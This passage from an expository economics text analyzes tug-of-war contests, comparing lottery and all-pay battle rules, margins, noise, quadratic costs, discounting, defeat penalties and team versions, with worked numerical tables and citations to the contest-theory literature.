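The ceiling comes from the discouragement effect. Once the follower is so far behind that it has almost no stake left, both players exert almost no effort. At margin 10, a player who is three ahead still has to extend the lead by seven, but the two players' expected combined effort over the rest of the contest is only about six millionths of the prize. Being three ahead is then nearly as good as having won, so whether the required lead is 4 or 10 makes little difference to earlier battles.

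### Noisier battles

How quickly total effort levels off depends on the success function. With a Tullock exponent of 1/2, effort has less influence on who wins a battle, and a lead discourages the follower less. A player who is one ahead has 2.47 times the opponent's stake, compared with 4.37 times under the lottery rule. The second pair of columns below shows the solution to the same value equations with this exponent. The bound from Theorem 1 also changes, because φ(1) is now 3/8.

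| Margin | Total effort, exponent 1 | Theorem 1 bound | Total effort, exponent 1/2 | Theorem 1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 98.4% | 51.0% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 63.2% | 99.6% | 54.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 63.2% | 99.9999% | 54.8% | 99.99% |

A larger required lead has a bigger effect here. It more than doubles total effort, and raising the lead to three and then four battles still makes a visible difference. However, the ceiling on total effort is lower, at just under 55%. In this comparison, requiring a larger lead recovers some of the effort lost to noise in the individual battles, but never all of it.

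### What a contest designer can gain

Suppose an organizer wants to maximize total effort and can choose only the margin. Under the lottery rule, going from a single battle to margin 2 raises total effort by 12.8% of the prize. Going to margin 3 adds less than half a percent, and larger margins add practically nothing.

Battles usually cost something to stage. If the organizer values a unit of effort at what it costs the players, moving from margin 1 to margin 2 is worthwhile as long as an extra battle costs less than about 8.8% of the prize. The cutoff falls to 0.43% for the move from margin 2 to margin 3. For the move from margin 3 to margin 4 it is about two millionths of the prize, so almost any staging cost would rule that move out.

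Average joint effort per battle falls as the margin rises, from 0.50 at margin 1 to 0.26 at margin 2, 0.18 at margin 3 and 0.06 at margin 10. An organizer who wants the players to fight hard in a typical battle, perhaps because spectators are watching, should therefore keep the margin at 1. The players would also prefer margin 1, where each expects to gain 0.250, to larger margins, where each expects about 0.185.

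A deadline reverses the players' preference. Wang's *Essays on Dynamic Tournaments* (2017) studies two players who choose their effort continuously over a fixed period, with costs that rise with the square of effort. A "mercy rule" ends the contest early if one player gets far enough ahead. Otherwise, the final scores decide the winner, with a lottery when they are close. In numerical solutions, total effort first rises and then falls as the required lead increases. A larger required lead keeps the players competing for longer but makes them try less hard on average. Once the contest is likely to run until the deadline, increasing the lead further only makes them try less hard. The players always prefer no mercy rule, unless staying in the contest is itself costly.

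Wang describes a contest in which a coin toss awards the prize if nobody has the required lead at the deadline. In the extreme case where the required lead is impossibly large, both players do nothing and wait for the toss. In a tug-of-war without a deadline, somebody has to build a lead to get the prize, so effort at a tie settles at 0.177 instead of falling to zero.

Without a deadline, some models produce a result that looks like the opposite of Theorem 2. Wang reports that in continuous-time contests studied by Moscarini and Smith and by Cao, total output grows without limit as the required lead increases. But output and cost are different in these models. If an effort of e costs e², producing one unit in a single battle costs 1, while producing a hundredth of a unit in each of a hundred battles costs 0.01 in total. A long contest can therefore yield a lot of output while the players'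 costs stay below the value of the prize. With linear costs, as in the worked example, effort equals cost, so total effort can't exceed the prize however large the required lead.

The effect of a larger required lead also depends on how effort moves the score. In Wang's model, as in a physical tug-of-war, progress depends on the difference between the two efforts, plus noise. Under the lottery rule, only their ratio counts, so a leader whose opponent has nearly given up can keep winning battles with very little effort.

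A designer can also change the prize. In the worked example, effort is proportional to the prize, so a larger prize does not change rent dissipation, the share of the prize that the players spend. This proportionality depends on the model. Smith and Moscarini (2007), in *Optimal Dynamic Contests*, find that the prize that maximizes total output is finite even if the designer can offer a larger one for free. If the prize is too large, the players fight an initial "war phase" and then make little effort unless the lead is very small. Smith and Moscarini conjecture that the best scoring rule would penalize the leader to keep the follower from giving up, although such a rule also makes taking the lead less attractive.

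Within the family of contests that Ewerhart and Teichgräber consider, a designer who can choose the victory rule freely always gets the most total effort from a match race, such as best of three. The ideal length of the race increases with the noise in each battle. Under the lottery rule, solving best of three backwards from the deciding battle gives total effort of 64.1%, already more than a tug-of-war can reach at any margin. The tug-of-war is typically best only when there is a binding limit on how complex the contest may be, since it requires keeping track of only the lead.

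## How safe a lead is

In the worked example, which has a required lead of 2, a player who is one ahead wins the next battle with probability 81.4%. The leader's chance of winning the contest is higher, because losing that battle only returns the score to a tie, where each player has an even chance. The leader therefore wins the contest with probability 0.814 + 0.186 × ½, or 90.7%, and the follower wins with probability 9.3%.

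### From battles to the contest

At larger margins there are more ways to get from one lead to another, so the calculation needs an equation for each lead. Let p(i) be the chance of winning the next battle from lead i, and Q(i) the chance of winning the contest. Then

Q(i) = p(i)·Q(i + 1) + [1 − p(i)]·Q(i − 1)

with Q(N) = 1 and Q(−N) = 0. Equal players have equal chances at a tie, so Q(0) = 1/2. Rearranging gives

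[Q(i + 1) − Q(i)] / [Q(i) − Q(i − 1)] = [1 − p(i)]/p(i)

Under the lottery rule with linear costs, the right-hand side is 1 divided by the stake ratio. The ratio is 4.37 at a lead of 1 and 44.5 at a lead of 2. For margin 3, let the step in Q from a tie to a lead of 1 be one unit. The next step is 1/4.37, or 0.229 units, and the last is 0.229/44.5, or 0.005 units. The three steps total 1.234 units and raise Q from 1/2 to 1, so one unit is 0.405. A player one ahead therefore wins the contest with probability 90.5%, and a player two ahead wins with probability 99.8%.

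With coin flips, all the steps have the same size. The table compares the two cases from the follower's side.

| Margin | Battles behind | Follower wins the contest, worked example | Follower wins the contest, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.5% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2% | 40.0% |

When each round is a coin flip, a larger required lead gives the player who is behind more time to recover. In the worked example, however, raising the required lead from 3 to 10 makes almost no difference to that player, because an opponent who is three ahead has practically won already.

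A leader can't lose without first returning to a tie, and from a tie each player wins half the time. The follower is therefore twice as likely to tie the score as to win. When the required lead is 3, a player who is one behind ties the score 19% of the time in the worked example and 67% of the time if each round is a coin flip.

Let c be the chance that the first leader ever falls behind. The follower draws level with probability 2Q(−1). From there, each player is equally likely to go ahead, and if the old leader does, the contest returns to its original position. So c = Q(−1)·(1 + c), which gives c = Q(−1)/Q(1). At margin 3, c is 10.5% in the worked example and 50% with coin flips.

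Many sports end on a clock instead of at a required lead, so how safe a lead is also depends on the time left. Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, use random walks to calculate how safe a lead of a given size is at a given time. If a fair coin decided who scored each point, a team leading by 5 would lose its lead at some stage about a third of the time with 25 points to come, and about 62% of the time with 100 to come. Their predictions generally agree with data on more than 1.25 million scoring events in roughly 40,000 games from four team sports. This suggests that the lead affects scoring in those sports far less than it affects battles in the worked example.

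### Why the follower keeps trying and the leader keeps winning

At margin 3, when the leader wins a battle and goes from one ahead to two ahead, the leader's effort falls from 0.122 to 0.006, because the prize is already nearly certain. But the follower's stake falls much faster than the leader's, so the leader becomes more likely to win the next battle despite making less effort.

Deng and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement of wins. Their Lemma 2 shows that every win raises the stake ratio in the winner's favor, for any success function of the kind they assume.

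Under the lottery rule, the follower never gives up completely, because even a small effort has some chance of winning a battle, and winning a battle always improves the follower's position. But a lead can make a player completely safe under the all-pay rule.

The leader's advantage can also disappear quickly. At margin 3, a player who is two ahead has a 0.2% chance of losing the contest. Losing one battle raises that to 9.5%, and losing a second raises it to 50%.

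Coming back also takes effort worth almost as much as the follower can expect to win. At margin 2, a player who is one behind wins the prize of 1 with probability 9.3% but expects to spend 0.087 on effort from then on, about 93% of the expected winnings, so the position is worth only 0.0064. The leader wins with probability 90.7% and expects to spend 0.182, so the leader's position is worth 0.725.

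These figures fit badly with Agastya and McAfee's example of a lawsuit. The plaintiff, who starts two behind, would win one case in six with coin flips but only about one in 480 in the worked example. The right to sue would be worth about three millionths of the amount at issue, so even a tiny filing fee would deter the plaintiff. Since people do bring lawsuits, either effort affects the outcome less than in the worked example, or plaintiffs start in a better position.

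Deng and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that a large enough lead makes victory almost certain, however large the margin required to win. In the worked example, a lead of 2 wins at least 99.7% of the time at every margin above 2. The result does not hold for coin flips, where a lead of 5 wins 75% of the time at margin 10, but only 52.5% at margin 100 and barely more than half the time at margin 1,000.

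The proof uses the same shrinking gaps between values that limit total effort. As the lead grows, these gaps make the shortfall, 1 − V(i), approach zero. A player's value can't exceed their chance of winning the prize of 1, so their chance of losing can't exceed the shortfall and also approaches zero. At margin 3, a player with a lead of 1 has a shortfall of 0.284 and a 0.095 chance of losing. At a lead of 2, these fall to 0.012 and 0.002.

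### When extra effort becomes more expensive

The worked example assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. *Perseverance and suspense in tug-of-war* (Karagözoğlu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the lottery rule but lets an effort of e cost e²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The paper describes the equilibrium as symmetric.

With these costs, the first small amount of effort is almost free and a large effort is very expensive. Both facts bring the players' efforts closer together. If the stakes are D and D′ and the efforts are x and y, the conditions for the best efforts become

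- first player: D·y/(x + y)² = x
- opponent: D′·x/(x + y)² = y

Dividing one by the other gives (x/y)² = D/D′. A player with four times the opponent's stake therefore exerts only twice the opponent's effort, rather than four times as much, as under linear costs.

The rest of the solution follows the same route as before, with the effort ratio taking the place of the stake ratio. Let t be the leader's effort divided by the follower's at one lead, and u the same ratio at the next lead. Calculating the gap between neighboring values in two ways gives

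t²(3t + 2)/(t + 2) = u²(2u + 1)/(2u + 3)

At a tie, t is 1 and the left-hand side is 5/3, so u is 1.57. Repeating the step gives 2.49 at a lead of 2 and 4.00 at a lead of 3. The leader therefore wins the next battle with probability 61% at a lead of 1, 71% at 2 and 80% at 3. When t is large, the left-hand side is close to 3t² and the right-hand side to u², so each extra battle of lead multiplies the effort ratio by about √3, or 1.73.

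To get the chance of winning the contest, we again add up the steps in Q, now dividing by the effort ratios. At margin 3, the steps above a tie are 1, 0.636 and 0.255 units, totaling 1.892. A player one behind wins the contest about 24% of the time, and a player two behind wins about 7% of the time. At margin 2, a player one behind wins 19% of the time.

The next table shows the efforts under both kinds of cost. The changes in effort from one lead to the next can be compared across the two kinds, but the amounts cannot, because a unit of effort costs a different amount under each.

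| Margin | Lead | Leader, linear | Follower, linear | Leader, quadratic | Follower, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.123 | 0.028 | 0.411 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.122 | 0.028 | 0.368 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.311 | 0.125 |

As the lead grows, the leader still exerts more effort than the follower, the ratio between their efforts still rises, and their joint effort still falls. At margin 3, joint effort is 0.67 at a tie, 0.60 at a lead of 1 and 0.44 at a lead of 2. But the leader's effort now rises when the first battle breaks the tie. Karagözoğlu and colleagues prove that this happens at every margin of 2 or more, and that the leader's effort falls with each further increase in the lead.

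The difference comes from how much the follower cuts effort. At margin 2, the winner of the first battle has a larger stake than before under both kinds of cost. With linear costs, the follower's effort falls to about 16% of its level at the tie, so the leader can cut effort too. With quadratic costs, the follower's effort stays at 70% of its level at the tie, and the leader has to work harder to protect the lead.

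Harris and Vickers reported a simpler pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where efforts increase as the gap between the competitors narrows. According to *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*, the quadratic-cost example they solved explicitly has an even number of positions, so the players can never be exactly level. Karagözoğlu and colleagues find the same pattern on such a line. Both players' efforts fall steadily as the lead grows, because there is no tie from which the leader's effort could rise.

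In the smallest contest with no tied position, one player needs a single win and the opponent needs two in a row. If the opponent wins a battle, the two players swap positions. With quadratic costs, the player closer to victory wins the next battle 56% of the time and the contest 69% of the time. With linear costs, the stake ratio is exactly 2, so these chances are 2/3 and 3/4. If coin flips decided the battles, they would be 1/2 and 2/3.

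#### Quadratic costs as noisier battles

Quadratic costs have the same effect on the contest as a lower Tullock exponent. If effort e costs e²/2, a player who spends c in a battle exerts effort √(2c). Under the lottery rule, the player wins the battle with probability √c/(√c + √c′), where c′ is the opponent's spending. This is the Tullock function with an exponent of 1/2, applied to spending instead of effort.

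The total costs for exponent 1/2 therefore still apply, such as 25% of the prize at margin 1 and 42% at margin 2. Doubling the prize doubles the players' costs, as it does when costs are linear, but raises their efforts by only 41%, because effort grows with the square root of cost.

Karagözoğlu and colleagues left open whether their results extend to success functions that raise effort to a power r, either below 1 or between 1 and 2. The same substitution helps here, because quadratic costs with exponent r are equivalent to linear costs with exponent r/2, which is at most 1. Deng and colleagues' theorems cover all these cases, so there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium and wins are self-reinforcing. The theorems don't establish whether the leader's own effort rises after the first win, and the linear worked example, which corresponds to r = 2, shows that it need not.

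Karagözoğlu and colleagues present their model as a better account of perseverance and suspense than one with the all-pay rule. Followers do persevere much more than under linear costs. At margin 3, a player who is two behind still makes 37% of the effort they made at a tie, compared with less than 0.1% under linear costs. However, in their equilibrium the first leader ever falls behind in only 24% of contests at margin 2, 31% at margin 3, and just under a third even at very large margins. The working paper's abstract nevertheless suggests that the advantage is likely to change hands.

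### Adding pure luck

Luck can also enter a battle in a way that no amount of effort can overcome. Suppose a battle depends on effort with probability q, and otherwise a fair coin decides it. The players choose their efforts before they know which will happen. If p is a player's chance under the original success function, the chance of winning the battle becomes

q·p + (1 − q)/2

Effort affects only the first term, so a player with stake D chooses the same effort as with stake qD and no coin toss. A player who makes no effort can still win a battle through the coin toss. Under the lottery rule, effort becomes q·p(1 − p)·D and the gain share becomes q·p² + (1 − q)/2.

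Deng and colleagues show in Remark 1 that such a mixture keeps the properties that their main results depend on. Wins are still self-reinforcing, and a large enough lead is still almost safe.

With linear costs, if half the battles depend on effort and the other half are coin tosses, the leader wins the next battle 60% of the time at a lead of 1, 67% at a lead of 2 and 70% at a lead of 3. The first figure is close to the one for quadratic costs, but the other two are lower. The leader's chance can't exceed 75%, however discouraged the follower is, because the follower wins half of the coin tosses.

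| Margin | Battles behind | Follower wins the contest, quadratic costs | Follower wins the contest, half coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 23.6% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 2 | 8.4% | 12.7% |

A player who is one behind at margin 10 wins 9.5% of the time when every battle depends on effort, 27.6% when half do and 45% when none do. Luck also changes the leader's effort in the same direction as quadratic costs do. When coin tosses decide half the battles, a player who goes one ahead at margin 2 raises their effort from 0.070 to 0.073.

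*From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* calculates how fast the leader's advantage grows under different combinations of luck and Tullock exponent, on a line without ends. The growth rates also apply to a tug-of-war, because the stake ratio doesn't depend on where the ends are. The leader's effort divided by the follower's grows as follows when the lead is large:

- exponent 1, no coin tosses: it roughly squares and doubles with each battle
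- exponent 1/2, no coin tosses: it roughly triples with each battle
- exponent 1, with coin tosses: it grows by a roughly constant amount per battle
- exponent 1/2, with coin tosses: it grows like the square of the lead

Effort here means the player's expenditure, so the factor for an exponent of 1/2 is 3, not √3. When half the battles are decided by coin toss and the exponent is 1, the constant amount is about 5.3.

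The extreme discouragement in the worked example is therefore a special case. With even a small amount of unavoidable luck, the effort ratio grows steadily rather than explosively once the lead is large enough. The ratio still grows without limit, but the leader's chance of winning a battle levels off at (1 + q)/2. From then on, the contest resembles a series of tosses of a biased coin. When the margin is wide, each one-battle increase in the lead divides the follower's chance of winning the contest by about (1 + q)/(1 − q). This factor is 3 if half the battles depend on effort, but only 1.02 if one in a hundred does.

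When luck decides most battles, a lead has to be very large before it is safe. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* studies the limit as q, the share of battles that depend on effort, approaches zero, and measures leads in units of 1/q battles. If one battle in a hundred depends on effort, one unit is 100 battles. In that case, with linear costs, the lottery rule and a very wide margin, a leader spends most when about 25 battles ahead, and a follower who is 100 battles behind still wins the contest about 14% of the time.

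## When the higher effort always wins the battle

Adding luck to each battle makes a lead less safe. Konrad and Kovenock solve the tug-of-war under the all-pay rule, which removes luck altogether, and show that any lead is then completely safe if the players are equal. Their players also discount the future, so a prize that arrives one battle later is worth δ times as much, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. The examples below use δ = 0.9.

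### One battle under the all-pay rule

Each player has one best effort under the lottery rule, but under the all-pay rule no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium when both players have something at stake. If A knew that B would exert 0.10, A would either exert slightly more and win for certain or exert nothing. If A exerted slightly more, B would do better to exceed A's effort or drop to zero. If B exerted nothing, A would cut back to almost nothing, and B could then win with little effort. The players therefore have to randomize, so that neither can predict the other's effort.

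Let D be the larger of the two stakes and D′ the smaller. In equilibrium

- the player with the larger stake draws an effort uniformly between 0 and D′
- the other player spends nothing with probability 1 − D′/D, and otherwise draws from the same range

Against this opponent, the first player wins with probability 1 − D′/D + x/D when exerting effort x. The expected gain is D times that probability, minus x, which equals D − D′ whatever x is. The player with the smaller stake wins with probability y/D′ when exerting effort y, so the expected gain is D′·(y/D′) − y = 0. Neither player has a reason to stop randomizing, because every effort in the range gives that player the same expected gain.

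On average, only the player with the larger stake gains from the fight, and the gain is the difference between the stakes. With stakes of 0.6 and 0.2, the first player gains 0.4 and the second gains nothing, compared with 0.3375 and 0.0125 under the lottery rule. The second player makes no effort in two-thirds of battles and wins one battle in six, compared with one in four under the lottery rule. Average efforts are 0.100 and 0.033, in the same three-to-one ratio as the stakes.

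### Equal players

Because the prize may be several battles away, a player at lead i now has a stake of D = δ[V(i + 1) − V(i − 1)]. If D′ is the opponent's stake, the value equation is

V(i) = δ·V(i − 1) + max(0, D − D′)

The first term is what the player gets by conceding the battle, and the second is the gain from fighting it.

Two equal players at a tie have equal stakes, so neither gains from the battle and V(0) = δ·V(−1). A player who is behind has the smaller stake and also gains nothing, so V(−1) = δ·V(−2), and so on down to defeat, which is worth zero. All these values, including V(0), are therefore zero.

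The follower gives up because catching up only brings a tie, which is worth nothing. A player who is one behind could win the next battle by spending a cent, since the leader spends nothing. But at a tie both players fight so hard that their average spending equals their average winnings, so the cent would be wasted. The leader wins the remaining N − 1 battles unopposed and collects the prize, so V(1) is δ^(N − 1).

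The players therefore exert effort only in the first battle, where each player's stake is δ^N. Each draws an effort uniformly between zero and that amount. At margin 3 with a discount factor of 0.9, the upper limit is 0.729, each player's effort averages 0.365, and the winner then takes two more battles without effort. A player who falls behind never wins the contest, whereas under the lottery rule a player who is one behind wins 9.5% of the time.

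The players' total effort averages 0.729, which is what a prize three battles away is worth today. Under the lottery rule, total effort never exceeds 63.2% of the prize. The argument for that limit doesn't apply under the all-pay rule, because it relied on players with equal stakes each having an expected gain of a quarter of their stake, and here their expected gain is zero. Total effort exceeds the discounted prize in half of all contests, because two independent uniform draws add up to more than the upper limit half the time.

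The follower's surrender depends on a tie-breaking rule. When both players spend nothing, Konrad and Kovenock award the battle to the player with the advantage. (Agastya and McAfee say the model uses a coin toss here, but neither the 2005 nor the 2006 version does.) With a coin toss, the leader would want to spend the smallest positive amount, and no such amount exists. The rule avoids this problem, but it isn't the reason the leader wins. If the follower had a very small stake instead of none, the leader would still win almost every battle.

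Discounting also simplifies part of the solution, because the one-step deviation principle now applies. Konrad and Kovenock can then prove that the Markov perfect equilibrium is unique without assuming that both players follow the same rule.

### Unequal players and the tipping states

Now suppose the prize is worth more to A than to B. The same analysis covers differences in ability, because a player whose effort costs half as much behaves like one who values the prize twice as much.

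Let position j be the one where A still needs j steps to win, so A has won at position 0 and B has won at position m. If m = 6, for example, a player needs a lead of 3 to win, position 3 is a tie, and A is one behind at position 4. At position j, the prize is worth δʲ·Z_A to A if A wins every battle from there, and δ^(m − j)·Z_B to B if B does. As j rises, the value to A falls and the value to B grows. Let j₀ be the smallest j below m at which the value to B is at least as large as the value to A.

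Konrad and Kovenock call j₀ − 1 and j₀ the tipping states. If B's figure is strictly larger at j₀, the players fight only at these two positions. On A's side of them, A wins every battle unopposed, and on B's side, B does. If the two figures are equal at j₀, the players fight only there, just as equal players fight only at a tie.

With prizes of 1.2 for A and 1 for B, A's discounted prize at position 3 is 0.875 and B's is 0.729, so A has the advantage. At position 4, A's falls to 0.787 and B's rises to 0.810, so the advantage passes to B. The tipping states are therefore 3 and 4.

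Two values remain unknown, A's at position 3 and B's at position 4. At position 3, A moves on to a certain victory by winning and to a position worth nothing by losing. B gets the value of position 4 by winning. A's value is the difference between these stakes, and the same reasoning gives B's value at position 4:

- V_A(3) = 0.9·[0.972 − V_B(4)]
- V_B(4) = 0.9·[0.900 − V_A(3)]

The solution is V_A(3) = 0.767 and V_B(4) = 0.119.

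| Position | A's lead | Value to A | Value to B | A's average effort | B's average effort | A wins the battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.080 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.972 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.767 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.007 | 93.9% |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.345 | 42.6% |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

From a tie, A wins the contest 96.4% of the time. B stays out of the first battle seven times out of eight, because winning it would only lead to position 4, where the two players fight hard on nearly even terms. If B wins the first battle, B goes on to win the contest 59% of the time, so a lead of one is far from safe here, unlike a lead between equal players.

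In a single all-pay battle for the same prizes, A would win only 58.3% of the time. Requiring a lead makes A almost certain to win despite having only a modest advantage, and it greatly reduces effort. From a tie, these players' combined effort averages about 0.10, compared with 0.729 for two players who both value the prize at 1. The winning chances are the same for any required lead of at least 2, because moving the ends further away shrinks the stakes at all the tipping states in the same proportion.

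With prizes of 1.3 and 1, neither player fights in a contest that starts from a tie. A's figure at position 4 rises to 0.853, above B's 0.810, so the tipping states move to 4 and 5. Even if B won the first battle, B's new position would still be worth nothing, so B lets A win three battles in a row. The prize is worth 0.948 to A at the start. If A starts one behind instead, the players fight, and A wins the contest 66% of the time.

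The two examples lie on either side of a threshold for the ratio of the prizes, 1/δ², which is 1.235 here. Above it, neither player makes any effort in a contest that starts level. If A's prize is more than 1.524 times B's, A wins without effort from every position except 5, where B needs only one more battle.

### The role of patience

As the discount factor δ rises, a prize several battles away loses less of its value, so how much each player values the prize matters more relative to how close each is to victory. The tipping point j₀ therefore moves in steps towards the weaker player's end as the players become more patient (Konrad and Kovenock, Proposition 4). With prizes of 1.2 and 1 and six steps between the ends, the tipping states are 3 and 4 when δ is below 0.913, and 4 and 5 when δ is between 0.913 and 0.955. When δ is above 0.955, A wins unopposed from everywhere except position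 5.

Very patient players avoid a fight if they differ even slightly. At a discount factor of 0.99, a prize about 2% larger is enough to make the opponent give up at a tie. Yet if the prizes are exactly equal, the players spend nearly everything the prize is worth. Real rivals seem unlikely to switch from one extreme to the other over so small a difference, which the model assumes they know precisely.

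Proposition 5 considers an organizer who doesn't know the prizes' values when setting the rules, though the players know them when they compete. If G(x) is the chance that Z_A/Z_B is at most x, a contest that starts level is peaceful with probability

G(δ²) + 1 − G(1/δ²)

Suppose both values are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution starting at zero. Then G(x) is x/2 for x up to 1, and the formula simplifies to δ². With a discount factor δ of 0.9, 81% of contests involve no fight, and with 0.99, 98% do not. As δ approaches 1, the share without a fight approaches 100% for any continuous distribution of the ratio.

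This gives Konrad and Kovenock an argument for tugs-of-war as institutions. With prizes of 1.2 and 1, a single all-pay battle leaves the two players with 0.18 between them, while a tug-of-war with margin 2 leaves them with 0.85. Once the discount factor δ exceeds 0.618, margin 2 leaves the players with more than a single battle does unless one prize is more than 1/(1 − δ) times the other, or ten times when δ is 0.9. When the prizes are that unequal, a single battle wastes so little that avoiding one round of delay matters more. Raising the margin above 2 only adds delay.

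Konrad and Kovenock suggest that this saving helps explain why hierarchies evolved among animals and why organizations pass hiring decisions through several committees. This explanation depends heavily on the battle rule, since equal players prefer a single battle under the lottery rule.

### Making defeat worse than delay

Konrad and Kovenock treat defeat as no worse than an unfinished contest. McAfee (2000) had earlier studied an all-pay tug-of-war in which defeat is worse, and Agastya and McAfee later developed the analysis in a paper with the same title. In both papers, equal efforts leave the lead unchanged.

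The penalty gives even a hopeless follower a reason to fight, because postponing a loss makes it smaller in present terms. Let the prize be 1 and the penalty c. A follower who is n steps from defeat and stops fighting has a value of −δⁿ·c. Winning one battle puts off the defeat by two steps compared with losing it, so far from the middle of the line the follower's stake is

δⁿ·(1 − δ²)·c

This stake is also the most effort either player exerts in the battle. It grows by a factor of 1/δ with each step towards defeat, an increase of 11% when δ = 0.9. Both sides therefore fight harder as the end approaches, whereas under the lottery rule their effort declines.

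The lead is only slightly less safe. At margin 3 with a penalty of 0.2, a follower who is one behind wins the next battle 1.7% of the time and the contest only 0.9% of the time. A follower who is two behind wins the next battle 7.6% of the time. As the penalty shrinks to zero, so does the follower's effort, and the outcome approaches Konrad and Kovenock's.

A larger penalty can produce a standstill in which neither player fights. The reason is the cost of finishing off an opponent who resists at every step. If the leader presses on from a position where the follower is n steps from defeat, the two players' joint value is

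δⁿ·[1 − c − n(1 − δ²)·c]

The last term is the price of overcoming the resistance. When n is large enough, the joint value turns negative.

Agastya and McAfee give the exact condition for a standstill equilibrium. With positions numbered from A's defeat, L₀ is the first position where the players' joint value is negative if B presses on to victory, and R₀ is the last where it is negative if A does. A standstill equilibrium exists if and only if R₀ ≥ L₀ + 3, and neither player fights from L₀ + 2 to R₀ − 2. For equal players, R₀ = 2N − L₀, so the margin N must be at least L₀ + 2.

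With a penalty of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, L₀ is 2, so a standstill is possible at margins of 4 or more. The table shows that contest.

| Battles behind | Value to follower | Value to leader | Highest possible effort | Follower wins the battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no fight |
| 1 | −0.184 | 0 | 0.184 | 84.2% |
| 2 | −0.648 | 0.205 | 0.482 | 35.1% |
| 3 | −0.720 | 0.763 | 0.137 | 9.6% |

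At the tie, either player could take the lead with almost no effort, but the lead is worth zero. The follower then has much more at stake in the next battle than the leader, because winning it returns the contest to the peaceful tie. Agastya and McAfee describe the follower's effort as a last-ditch attempt to force a draw. The player who is one behind usually wins this battle, which reverses the usual pattern. In so short a contest, the fighting is also fiercest when a player is two behind, rather than on the edge of defeat.

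McAfee shows that the standstill and a fight to the finish can both be equilibria of this contest with the same prizes and penalties. In the fighting equilibrium, each player at the tie expects to lose 0.52, so both would prefer the standstill, but neither can bring it about by unilaterally ceasing to fight. With these numbers, both kinds of equilibrium exist at margins 4 to 11, and only the standstill remains from margin 12.

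The two players' penalties for losing can differ. Agastya and McAfee apply the model to colonial wars, where defeat may destroy the defenders but only sends the colonial power home. As the defenders' penalty grows without limit, the positions from which the colonial power can expect to win disappear, unless it wins instantly. Making effort easier for the colonial power has the opposite effect, so the model predicts a winner only once both effects are quantified.

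### Teams

The follower in Konrad and Kovenock's model gives up because the effort of fighting later battles cancels out their benefit. This reason no longer applies if somebody else will fight those battles.

Häfner and Konrad replace each player with a team and permanently assign one member to each position on the line, where opposing members fight under the all-pay rule. They show that the peaceful equilibria of the single-player contest then disappear, because members can leave future effort to their teammates. In the standstill in the table, a lead of one is worth zero to a single player because the expected effort of 0.029 in the next battle cancels the expected benefit. A team member at the tie would leave that effort to a teammate, and so has something to gain by attacking.

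In Häfner's *Clausewitz on Auctions* (2012), each team sends a new, randomly chosen member into every battle. Each member knows privately how much the team's final victory is worth to them, and the opponent knows only the range of possible values. The published version, *A Tug-of-War Team Contest* (2017), proves that the contest has a unique Markov perfect equilibrium, in which effort depends on the member's own valuation and the current lead.

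The 2012 model has no discounting and uniformly distributed values, so a team's chance of winning a battle is the same at every lead. Nobody subtracts the effort of later battles when valuing a win, so winning a battle raises one team's chance of overall victory by exactly as much as it lowers the other's. The two sides' stakes, as a share of what victory is worth to them, are therefore equal at every lead, and the discouragement effect disappears.

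Two equal teams match the coin-flip benchmark, even though luck plays no part once the members have chosen their efforts. *Team Contests with Multiple Pairwise Battles* similarly reports that past outcomes in a race don't distort later battles between new pairs of team members.

Teams also remove the limit on total effort. If victory is worth between 0 and 1 to each member and the two teams are equal, a member's effort averages 1/(6N). The contest lasts N² battles on average, so the two teams' total effort averages N/3. That is 1 at margin 3 and 3.3 at margin 10, although an average member values victory at only 0.5. Each member's effort is sensible given their own valuation, but nobody takes account of all the others who will have to fight.

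When one team is stronger, both sides fight hardest when that team is close to losing. For example, if the stronger team wins 60% of battles and a lead of two wins the contest, both sides' efforts are 2.25 times as high when that team is one behind as when it is one ahead. The weaker team fights hard because it is unlikely to reach this position again, and the stronger team because losing the next battle would waste a good chance of winning the contest.

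### Choosing between the two rules

The direct way to choose between the all-pay rule and the lottery rule is to look at how the winner is decided once the players have made their efforts. The all-pay rule suits cases where a fixed procedure rewards the higher effort without error. McAfee's example is a politician who keeps every bribe and votes as the highest briber wishes. The lottery rule suits cases where chance also affects the result. If effort is measurable, the share of battles won by the side that made less effort shows which rule fits, because under the all-pay rule it should be zero.

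Under the lottery rule, a player facing the same opponent at the same lead should exert the same effort each time, whereas under the all-pay rule effort should vary unpredictably between zero and the upper limit. Variation in effort is weaker evidence of which rule applies when players' costs or valuations change from battle to battle, as they do between members of Häfner's teams.

Comebacks are the most visible difference, as Karagözoğlu and colleagues emphasize. Under the all-pay rule, there should be no comebacks between equal single players who face no penalty for losing. Experimenters have tested this prediction in the laboratory. Tennis games that return to deuce several times don't fit this prediction.

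A comeback alone doesn't rule out the all-pay rule, however, since penalties, teams and unequal players can each produce one under that rule. Before attributing a comeback to luck, an analyst should check the simple model's assumptions that defeat is no worse than an unfinished contest and that the same people supply the effort in every battle. Neither is likely to hold in a war. In a lawsuit, Agastya and McAfee treat a defendant's win the same as a lapsed case, because the defendant pays nothing either way. They therefore expect plaintiffs in a weak position to drop the case without formally losing it.

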